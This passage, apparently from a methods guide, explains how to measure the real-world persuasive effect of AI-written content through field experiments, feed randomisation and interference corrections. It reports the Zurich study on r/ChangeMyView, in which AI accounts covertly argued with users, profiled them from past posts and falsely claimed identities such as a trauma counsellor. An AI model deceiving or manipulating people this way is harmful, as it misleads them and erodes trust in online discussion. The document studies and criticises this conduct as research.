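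An evaluator with enough money can combine such a survey with a Brand Lift test for each ad. The survey measures the effect of the wording alone, while the lift results also depend on the audience each ad attracts. If the human text is more persuasive in the survey but the AI ad produces more lift on the platform, the AI ad's audience may explain the difference. The evaluator can check this by seeing whether the human text is also more persuasive among survey participants who resemble the people the AI ad reached.

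## Test AI-written replies in live discussions

Researchers can test AI-written messages on a real platform by replying to a random selection of posts and recording what the posts' authors do next. This lets researchers choose whom each message addresses, whereas advertisers can't choose which members of a target audience see an ad. Few researchers have tried this method, and the best-known attempt, on Reddit, led to a scandal.

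### How to run the experiment

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether AI-written replies change the minds of people who post doubts about vaccines.

1. Decide which posts are eligible and collect them as they appear, using each author only once.
2. Have the AI draft a reply to every eligible post, and have a person check each draft.
3. Assign each post at random to an AI reply, a human-written reply or no reply.
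4. Post the replies after similar delays and from similar accounts.
5. Record the outcomes at fixed times, including whether the post still exists.
6. Compare the groups as assigned, even if the platform hid a reply or the author deleted the post.

Checking the drafts before assigning posts to groups keeps the groups alike, because posts the AI can't answer well drop out before assignment.

Random assignment makes the authors, topics and existing audiences similar across groups, on average. The platform still decides where the reply appears in the thread and whether anyone sees it. Reddit can "shadow-ban" an account, which lets it keep posting but hides its posts from everyone else. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers in the Reddit scandal started with 34 accounts and lost 21 to shadow bans within two weeks. Hidden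 replies dilute the intent-to-treat effect, just as unseen ads do in a lift test.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-powered accounts to comment there without telling anyone. The university has never released the researchers' names, but their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure.

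Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Language models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the text. The reply usually appeared about 15 minutes later.

| Reply | What the AI used | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
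| Personalised | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from past posts | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The random assignment supports comparisons only among the three AI rows. Personalised and generic replies came from the same mix of models, so the gap between them measures the effect of the personal details, apart from the problem of deleted posts discussed below. The estimate is very imprecise, however. If the groups were about equal in size, the interval around the 1-point advantage runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The community-aligned replies did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, a barely significant difference. They all came from GPT-4o rather than a mix of three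 models, so the special training may not explain the difference.

### Why 18% against 3% is not a fair comparison

The human commenters chose which posts to answer. Skilled debaters may choose posts where they expect to win the argument, which would make the AI look worse than it is. Other differences bias the comparison in the AI's favour.

One difference is how successes were counted. The AI accounts usually commented once per post, while the human figure pools every comment made directly under a post, so posts with many comments dominate it. In a hypothetical example, one post gets 5 human comments, 1 of which earns a delta, and another gets 95, 2 of which earn deltas. The pooled human success rate is 3%. But an AI that commented once on each post, and was exactly as persuasive as the average human there, would succeed 20% of the time on the first post and about 2% on the second, an average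 of 11%.

Choosing the best of 16 drafts can also make the replies better than a typical AI reply. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is about 1.8 SD better than the average draft. Even if the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the draft it picks would be about 0.5 SD better than average. A propagandist could select drafts the same way, so a risk assessor should include this advantage, but someone who wants to know how persuasive a typical AI reply is should remove it.

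Speed could help too, because an early reply may reach an author who is still reading and get credit for an argument that others would have made an hour later. The Zurich researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and across topics and levels of readability. These checks help, but people who reply within 15 minutes may differ from those who take longer. Randomising the delay would separate the effect of speed from those differences.

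Their best reply to the criticism that their baseline was weak is a comparison with individual users, for which they calculated the success rate of everyone who had made at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Community-aligned replies ranked in the 88th and 75th percentiles of the same two groups. Careless occasional commenters therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the regular users chose which posts to answer, and nobody knows whether it was easier or harder to change minds on those posts than on the ones the AI answered.

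The experiment also had no group of posts without an AI reply. An AI comment might win a delta that a human comment would otherwise have won, and so change no additional minds. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used accounts that looked human or were plainly bots to give awards to randomly chosen Reddit users, and gave other users nothing. Many recipients sent the human-looking accounts a friendly message. Without the comparison group, these messages might have been taken as a sign that the awards had worked, but recipients were no more active afterwards than users who got no award.

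Even a fair comparison would have tested the AI's invented biographies along with its arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. A language model labelled 43% of them as claiming a personal identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. The AI had no such experience, so these claims were false. The archive doesn't record each comment's condition, so outsiders can't test whether the invented biographies earned the comments their deltas.

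The results also come from people who had asked strangers to change their minds. Someone who comes across the same argument without asking for it may react quite differently. A delta is a public acknowledgement, sometimes of a small point, and nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed.

### What happens when deleted posts drop out

The Zurich researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded the 55% that someone later deleted. The AI-written comments may have influenced which posts were deleted.

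Deleted posts can make equally persuasive replies appear to differ, just as dropouts can distort a survey. In an invented example, two kinds of reply each go to 350 authors and each persuade 35 of them. The first kind annoys 150 of the unpersuaded authors into deleting their posts, and the second annoys 250 into doing so. If only the remaining posts are counted, the first kind appears to persuade 17.5% of authors (35 of 200) and the second 35% (35 of 100), although each persuaded 10%.

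| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, out of all posts | 35 of 350 (10%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| Persuaded, out of posts kept | 35 of 200 (17.5%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

The more annoying reply looks twice as persuasive.

If the groups on r/ChangeMyView were of equal size, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas from 478 posts, or 15%. In the worst case, where none of the 583 discarded posts would have produced a delta, the overall rate would be just under 7%. That is still more than twice the human figure, although the human figure might fall too if it also leaves out deleted posts, which is unclear from the abstract.

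Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by saving each thread at short intervals. Oda and colleagues recorded votes and comments every two hours for two days. With these records, evaluators can count a deleted post as a success if a delta was awarded before the deletion and as a failure otherwise. Dropping a post is safe only if the reason for dropping it could not depend on the reply, for example if the author deleted the post before the reply went up.

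### AI replies to hateful posts

Two teams tested AI-written counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts, on the platform now called X. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) looked for Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. They posted 753 replies written by GPT-4 from an account that disclosed it was a bot, and left 729 similar tweets unanswered as a control group. Their main outcome was new likes divided by new views over the following days.

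| Hateful tweets | New likes per view, control | With AI reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 3.46% | 2.66% | −23% |
| Original, at least 100 new views | 3.65% | 3.37% | −8% |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 10 new views | 3.31% | 3.62% | +8% |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 100 new views | 3.79% | 3.19% | −16% |

Only the 23% drop was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.027. That figure appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. Podolak and colleagues also report a *p*-value of 0.003 from a resampling method, but that method doesn't account for uncertainty in the AI group's average, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

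The groups may also have differed before any likes came in. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the tweet wasn't hateful. The other 168 failed for reasons such as poor quality or invented facts. Control tweets had no drafts, so none could drop out for those reasons. If GPT-4's drafts failed more often for certain kinds of tweet, the control group kept more of those tweets. Requiring a minimum number of new views is also risky, because the reply may affect how many views a tweet gets.

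Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a stronger test with 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. They randomly assigned each user to receive one of four kinds of reply or none. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation. Each was either a stock message written by people or one that the model Llama 3 tailored to the post. The table gives the results two weeks later.

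| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjustment for users' earlier behaviour, the stock warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per user. AI-written appeals to empathy made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post. AI replies also did worse than stock ones in two comparisons, with 0.84 more hateful posts after warnings and 2.8 points more toxicity after appeals to empathy.

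These figures support little more than the title's "may backfire." Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, of which four had *p*-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one. But the comparisons overlap, so false positives tend to occur together, and none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. The sample may also have been too small, although Bär and colleagues doubt this because earlier studies used fewer people. With about 530 users per group, the confidence interval for a difference in deletion rates extends roughly 3 percentage points each way, which is large compared with the control group's rate of 7%.

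The experiment also can't establish that AI writes worse counterspeech than people do. The AI replies were tailored and the human ones weren't, so either authorship or tailoring could explain a difference. Adding tailored human replies and stock AI replies would separate the two. In a survey experiment, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, found that crowdworkers sometimes rated tailored AI replies as more persuasive than generic AI ones. But the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's post, so their ratings may not reliably predict how its author would react.

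Bär and colleagues handled missing users well. They excluded 99 people who had changed their privacy settings or been suspended and 15 who opted out, together 4% of the original sample. They found no significant difference in losses between the treatment and control groups. They also treated deletion of the original post as an outcome instead of discarding the user.

### Do fewer likes mean changed minds?

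Podolak and colleagues hoped that their replies would make hateful tweets less convincing. If likes per view fell, the replies may have had that effect, or different people may have seen the tweets.

For example, a tweet without a reply might get 40 likes from 1,000 views, all by sympathisers, a rate of 4%. If an AI reply starts an argument, the platform might instead show the tweet to 600 sympathisers, who still like it at 4%, and 300 other people, who like it at 1%. The tweet then gets 27 likes from 900 views, or 3%. Likes per view have fallen by a quarter because the audience changed, although nobody has changed their mind.

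Something like this could have happened in Poland. Among original tweets with at least 10 new views, other users' replies per view rose from 0.32% to 0.81% when the bot had answered, and X's ranking system takes replies into account. Podolak and colleagues point out that the typical tweet in the AI group got slightly fewer views than the typical control tweet (78 versus 87.5), which counts against the idea that the replies simply spread the hate further. But we can't tell from view counts who the viewers were. Some readers may also have agreed with the tweet but not wanted to like it in front of critics.

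Bär and colleagues' outcomes are less exposed to this problem because a user's later posts don't depend directly on who saw the original one. But they measure what users do rather than what they believe, and someone warned about their reputation may stop posting insults but still believe them. To find out whether readers changed their minds, an evaluator could show consenting participants the same thread with and without the AI reply, then ask for their opinions.

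### Consent and deception

The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In their public announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI content. They objected especially to accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and to the profiling of authors from their past posts. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

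The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent. That is a serious argument for studying unaware users, but it doesn't justify the false claims of trauma, which weren't needed to test whether AI arguments work. Ho reports that the ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

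The harm can also extend beyond the people who received replies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert, who asked whether members could still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A forum for changing minds depends on that trust, and debriefing people individually can't restore it.

The university first told the moderators that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Only a short abstract of this striking field evidence on AI persuasion is available, so outsiders can't check how many posts disappeared from each group or what the replies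 to them achieved.

Other field experimenters have also gone without individual consent. Bär and colleagues argue that X users agree to receive public replies when they accept the terms of service. That is not consent to be studied, but the team kept its replies brief, checked each one, told users about the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that they used mild deception without consent, and say that collecting more data would be ethically problematic because their awards brought no apparent benefit. This is awkward for the whole method, because detecting small effects requires large samples, and therefore more people who never agreed to take part.

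In several studies, researchers obtained consent first and hid only what was necessary for the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly paired participants with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. This provided the randomised comparison between AI and humans that the Reddit experiment lacked. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned at the end whether their persuader had been human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which everyone in the treatment groups talked to a chatbot, and the only deception was telling some of them it was a person.

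Researchers can also build their own forum. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), participants spent ten minutes in each of three conversations on a site resembling a social media platform, some with AI tools that suggested comments. Researchers can control the order of replies and keep every post on such a site, although people may argue differently when they are paid to take part. Velez and colleagues made the setting more natural by recruiting people to use an AI assistant and including persuasive messages in its ordinary answers.

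A live forum could combine these approaches. Moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask beforehand. With their permission, a team could recruit members who agree that they may receive AI-written replies over the next six months without being told which ones. The team could randomly assign AI or human replies to those members' posts and debrief them at the end. Volunteers might be warier than other members, but the comparison would still be fair because the same volunteers would receive both kinds of reply.

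## Randomise what people see in their feeds

People mostly see AI-written posts while scrolling past hundreds of other posts. To study this kind of exposure, researchers recruit users and randomly vary what their feeds contain for days or months. Because researchers assign the feeds at random, the algorithm's targeting can't bias the comparison.

### Four ways to change a feed

The most powerful way to randomise feeds is to have the platform change them. Meta did this with a group of academics around the 2020 US election. One of their experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Such collaborations are rare. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that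 outside academics can request changes but depend on the platform's staff to make them.

A cheaper way is to pay people to change their feed setting. Researchers survey the participants, randomly assign each one a feed that the platform already offers, remind them to stick to it and survey them again. This doesn't need the platform's permission, but researchers can test only the feeds that the platform offers.

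Researchers can also reorder posts in the participant's web browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, describe the steps:

1. The participant installs a browser extension.
2. When the participant opens the site, the extension intercepts each batch of posts (about 35 on X) before the browser displays it.
3. A model scores the posts, either on the participant's computer or on the researchers' server.
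4. The extension moves, removes or adds posts and passes the batch on to the browser.

Moving posts down is easier than moving them up, because the batch contains only posts that the platform has already selected. Scoring slows the feed, so the control group's posts should go through the same steps and then appear in their original order, which keeps the delay similar for both groups. The main weakness is that extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

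The newest way to randomise what people see in their feeds is to run a custom feed on Bluesky, an open social network similar to X. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed operator's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. The list can include any public post on the network, and the server can randomly assign different lists to different users. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) puts the number of custom feeds at roughly 40,000.

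Attracting users is harder than building the feed. Greenwood and Garg's feed of posts about academic papers draws about 1,000 users a day (*Paper Skygest*, 2026). About half of the people who got past the consent notices rarely returned after the first week. An experiment with 500 people per group and no baseline answers has 80% power only for effects of about 0.18 SD or more.

| Method | What researchers control | What they can log | Who can do it |
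|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's cooperation | Any part of the ranking, on any device | Everything users see and do on the platform | Platform staff and academics they choose |
| Paid change of setting | Which existing feed a person uses | Survey answers and public activity; posts seen only if participants install extra software | Anyone with a survey budget |
| Browser extension | Order of the posts that reach a computer, plus removals and additions | Posts that appear on screen, time spent, likes and shares | Teams with programmers |
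| Custom feed | Every post in that feed and its position | Posts sent to each user, public likes and reposts | Anyone who can run a server and attract users |

Users may not see every post that a custom feed sends them. Greenwood and Garg couldn't distinguish real visits from cases where Bluesky loaded a feed in advance for people who never opened it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest giving participants a modified Bluesky app that could record what appears on the screen and for how long.

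### What happened when X users switched the algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their setting and returning for the final survey, which 4,965 people completed.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. They compared people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and kept it.

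The study's main index combined opinions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. For example, 25.2% of the people who switched on the algorithm thought the investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party allegiance nor hostility between supporters of different parties changed significantly.

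Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 SD, again in the conservative direction, and its *p*-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. This null result is informative because the interval excludes a liberal shift anywhere near 0.12 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People who later return to the chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they followed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the change.

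Data from a browser extension, which recorded what participants would see under each setting, whichever one they were using, provided some support for this. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't randomise whom people followed, so they can't tell how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts.

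The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the people who chose each feed. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for chronological users and then switch it off again for a random half of them.

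### From the assigned feed to the feed people used

The 0.12 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who ignored their assigned setting. In the final survey, 85.4% of participants reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the browser extension, which recorded the actual setting, 89.2% were on their assigned feed.

To estimate the effect on people who comply, we can assume that some participants would use the algorithm whatever their assignment, some would never use it, and the rest would do as asked. Only the last group's feeds depend on the assignment, so the whole intent-to-treat effect must come from them. Dividing that effect by the group's share of participants gives the average effect on its members, as with ads that only some people see.

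Researchers can't identify every complier, because someone assigned to the algorithm who uses it might have used it anyway. But they can calculate the share who comply by subtracting the share of the control group that used the algorithm from the share of the treatment group that did. The formula is therefore

effect on those who comply = intent-to-treat effect / (share using the algorithm in the treatment group − share using it in the control group)

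If 85% of people in each of Gauthier and colleagues' groups used the feed they were assigned, then 85% of the treatment group and 15% of the control group used the algorithm. The difference is 70 percentage points, so the corrected effect is 0.12 / 0.70 ≈ 0.17 SD. Dividing by 0.85 would wrongly ignore the people in the control group who used the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues describe their corrected and uncorrected estimates as very similar. In this rough calculation they are further apart than that, but the gap is still small compared with the width of the confidence interval.

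The correction requires the assignment to affect opinions only through the feed that people use. If being asked to try a new feed also made people read more political news elsewhere, the estimated effect of the feed would wrongly include the effect of that reading. The correction also requires that nobody does the opposite of what they are asked simply because they were asked.

Researchers also have to measure compliance accurately. If people exaggerate how well they complied, the calculated share of compliers is too high and the corrected effect is too small. Comparing only the people who claim to have complied would be worse because it would bring back self-selection. The corrected effect applies only to compliers, who may react differently from people who would refuse to change their feed.

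### Why Meta's experiments found no political effect

The chronological feed in Meta's experiment substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, it also increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content people saw on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. It had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, reports that attitudes in the same project also didn't change when people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, or when they saw fewer reshared posts.

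Browser experiments, by contrast, have changed how people feel about the other party. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored political posts on eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days, then a browser extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week.

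The 1,256 participants who finished were in two experiments, each with its own control group. Among the 727 people in the first, moving hostile posts down made feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Among the 529 in the second, adding hostile posts made feelings 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Neither result is strong evidence alone, since both intervals come close to zero. But if hostile posts had no effect, two independent experiments would both give significant results in the predicted directions less than once in a thousand tries.

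*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. It tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insulting ones. On average, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. This effect is tiny, but the browser extension couldn't change participants' phone feeds, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them.

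The findings of Meta's chronological-feed experiment and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment are compatible. Both switched an algorithm off for people who were used to it, and neither found that this had a political effect. Meta's experiment didn't test switching one on, so it can't rule out that the algorithm had influenced people earlier.

The treatments also differed. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, seeing more untrustworthy posts might have increased hostility while seeing fewer uncivil ones reduced it. Piccardi and colleagues mainly changed one kind of content, which they chose because they expected it to affect hostility. They cut people's exposure to it by 91%.

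Which outcome a study measures matters too. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about policy and current events but not in hostility between parties, and hostility may be harder to shift by changing a whole feed. The platforms and years also differ, and an algorithm that favoured conservative posts on X in 2023 may not resemble Facebook's in 2020. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

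### How to test AI-made posts in a feed

These experiments estimate the effect of a ranking system or a type of content, but not of AI authorship, because the researchers didn't randomise whether people saw AI-made or human-made posts. So Gauthier and colleagues' 0.12 SD doesn't measure how persuasive AI-written posts are, even if some posts in those feeds were AI-written.

An evaluator could adapt the browser method to AI-made posts as follows:

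1. Recruit users who agree to have their feeds reordered, and ask for their opinions on several issues. Record their ordinary feeds for a few days to check that they see enough AI-made posts on those issues. Piccardi and colleagues used a similar check and accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.
2. Classify every incoming post by whether AI made it, what it is about and which side it takes. Do this for all participants, before they see the posts.
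3. Randomly assign participants to have AI-made posts moved up, moved down or left in place.
4. Log each post that appears on the screen, its position and how long it stays there. When the extension moves a post, log what takes its place.
5. Ask for participants' opinions again after several weeks and after several months, without mentioning AI-made posts.
6. Compare the groups as assigned, then use the logs to correct for actual exposure.

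Moving a post a few places can affect how users respond to it. On Greenwood and Garg's feed, users were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first as one that had never appeared higher than fifth. The feed sorted posts by time instead of predicted appeal, so the ranking didn't favour posts that people would like. Some of the difference might still come from timing, for example if people opened the feed just after a friend had posted.

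Step 4 is important because an experiment can move many posts that the user would never have seen anyway. Piccardi and colleagues' extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each treated user's feed. But participants viewed an average of only 158 posts a day, of which about 11%, or roughly 17, were hostile before the experiment. A 91% cut means they saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day. An evaluator who divided the effect by the 85 posts moved, instead of by those 15, would make each post look less than a fifth as influential as it was.

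The experiment would also have to be large. Without baseline answers, detecting an effect as small as that of covert chatbot persuasion would require more people in each group than Stray and colleagues had in total. A smaller study could still detect larger effects on specific issues, especially if AI-made posts about those issues were common in participants' feeds.

### How detector errors and replacement posts change the estimate

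A detector that mislabels posts weakens the treatment. Suppose a participant's feed would show 100 posts a day about an issue, 20 of them AI-made, and the extension replaces every post that the detector flags with an unflagged post on the same issue. If the replacements contain the same share of AI-made posts as the other unflagged posts, then

fall in AI-made posts = posts replaced × (AI share of flagged posts − AI share of unflagged posts)

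The table applies this to a perfect detector, one with the error rates that RINE (the image detector described earlier) had on images from early 2023, and one with RINE's error rates on images from late 2025.

| Detector | Posts replaced | AI-made posts removed | AI-made posts among replacements | Net fall in AI-made posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 75%, with 30% false alarms | 39 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
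| Catches 39%, with 30% false alarms | 32 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

If replacing all 20 AI-made posts would change opinions by 1 point and each post mattered equally, the experiment would show a change of 0.6 points with the better imperfect detector and about 0.1 with the worse one. An evaluator who didn't know the error rates might conclude that AI-made posts have no effect. Checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts by hand would help correct the estimate, unless the detector mainly missed the most convincing AI-made posts.

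Replacement posts matter even when the detector is perfect, because the experiment measures the difference between two posts:

measured effect = effect of the AI-made post − effect of the post that replaces it

Suppose an AI-made post raises support for a carbon tax by 0.3 points. The measured effect is 0.1 points if its replacement also argues for the tax and raises support by 0.2, but 0.5 points if the replacement argues against the tax and lowers support by 0.2. Replacing it with a post about gardening would give the full 0.3, assuming the gardening post doesn't affect support for the tax.

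The right replacement for AI-made posts therefore depends on the question. To measure the effect of seeing AI-made posts at all, an evaluator can replace them with unrelated posts. To measure what difference AI makes, the evaluator can use human-made posts that argue the same side of the same topic. Letting the platform choose the replacements shows what would happen if it demoted AI-made posts and changed nothing else.

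Replacing posts can also change how people feel about the feed. Two of Stray and colleagues' rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes, made people's reported experiences of the platforms worse. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. Participants annoyed by a feed may use it less, which changes their exposure to everything else in it.

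With a record of what people viewed, the compliance correction can also estimate the effect per post. Suppose support for the tax is 0.6 points lower in the group whose AI-made posts were moved down, and that group viewed 12 fewer of them a day than the control group. Dividing 0.6 by 12 gives 0.05 points for each AI-made post a day that another post replaced throughout the study. This average gives more weight to people whose feeds changed most. It also includes the effect of the replacement posts, so the evaluator shouldn't describe it as the effect of AI-made posts alone.

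AI-made posts and their human-made replacements may differ in their pictures, length and the accounts that publish them, even if they cover the same topic and the detector is perfect. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could commission AI and human versions of the same message and randomly choose which one each participant sees in a given position in the feed. They would then know who made each post without using a detector.

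A custom feed suits this design because both versions can be real posts from openly identified research accounts. With a browser extension, the researchers would have to imitate a post's like, reply and share buttons, and a broken button could reveal the experiment to participants. On Bluesky the buttons already work, but the two versions could collect different likes and replies, which could influence later participants. The researchers could limit this by hiding the counts and replies in a modified app.

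## Allow for posts that compete for the same attention

Some experiments assign the treatment to creators rather than viewers. A platform that offers an AI writing tool may test it by giving it to a random half of its creators. Such tools are already common. TikTok's Symphony Assistant writes and refines video scripts, according to *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026). Random assignment makes the two groups of creators alike at the start, but their posts then compete for the same views, so a tool that helps one group may hurt the other. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome.

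### A gain that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose ten posts about the tram line compete for 100 views. Five creators use the AI tool, and their posts get 56 views, or 11.2 each. The other five posts get 44, or 8.8 each. In the test, the tool appears to raise reach by 27%. But if all ten creators used it, their posts would get 10 views each, the same as if nobody used it. The gap of 2.4 views combines a gain of 1.2 for each post made with the tool and a loss of 1.2 for each of the others.

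The 27% figure is still useful to a single creator. In a large feed, someone who starts using the tool can expect about 27% more views no matter how many others already use it, because one more user hardly changes the competition. Every creator therefore has a reason to adopt the tool, even though as a group they gain no reach.

Persuasion per view doesn't cancel out in this way. If each view of an AI-made post also changed opinions by 10% more, the test would show a 40% larger total effect per post (1.27 × 1.1 ≈ 1.40), while full adoption would increase the effect by only 10%. The total number of views may also change. If the tool made the feed more interesting and people viewed 105 posts instead of 100, the true gain in reach would be 5%.

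### The wrong sign on Weixin Channels

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this problem on Weixin Channels, the short-video platform inside China's largest messaging app. They tested a new algorithm for promoted videos, which creators pay the platform to show. For eight days in 2024, the platform scored a random half of the creators' videos with the new algorithm and the other half with the old one. Videos from both halves competed for each promotional slot a viewer reached.

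Videos scored by the new algorithm got 56% of the views. Their viewers differed from the other group's by 7% to 9% on four traits that predict engagement.

Zhan and colleagues used a double-sided design to find out what full adoption would do. They randomly divided creators and viewers into three separate markets of equal size, and viewers could see videos only from their own market. They ran the ordinary test in the first market. The second used only the new algorithm and the third used only the old one, so the two algorithms did not compete within either market. Comparing the second and third markets gave a benchmark for three measures of engagement, whose definitions the platform keeps confidential.

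| Outcome | Benchmark from separate markets | Simple comparison of creators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant effect | Significant gain |
| 2 | Significant loss | Significant gain |
| 3 | Gain | Gain |

On outcome 2, the simple comparison would have led the platform to adopt the worse algorithm. Dividing by the views each group received, instead of by its share of creators, also gave the wrong sign, because it doesn't correct for who the viewers were.

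An AI tool that makes posts less appealing could appear to improve them, just as the worse ad appeared to win in Braun and Schwartz's example of Poets and Quants. If the ranking algorithm showed AI-made posts mostly to people who like many posts, those posts could earn more likes per view even if the tool made every viewer less likely to like them.

### How to correct the simple test

Running separate markets is expensive, so Zhan and colleagues also developed a way to correct the ordinary test.

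1. For each slot, list the videos that could have won it (they used the top 15), which algorithm scored each one, and which one won.
2. Fit a model of the competition. Each video gets a baseline score for that viewer, plus a bonus or penalty if the new algorithm scored it.
3. Fit another model that predicts how the viewer would respond to each video if it won.
4. Simulate every slot twice, with all the videos under the new algorithm and then with all of them under the old one. Multiply each video's chance of winning by the predicted response, add up the results and compare the two totals.
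5. Use the random assignment to correct for errors in the fitted models.

The model in step 2 gives each video this chance of winning:

chance of winning = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the videos in the running

If two otherwise equal posts compete and an AI tool adds 0.24 to one post's score, that post wins 56% of the time, since e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 and 1.27 / 2.27 ≈ 0.56. If the tool adds 0.24 to both scores, each post wins half the time. The simulation therefore removes the gain that existed only because some creators lacked the tool.

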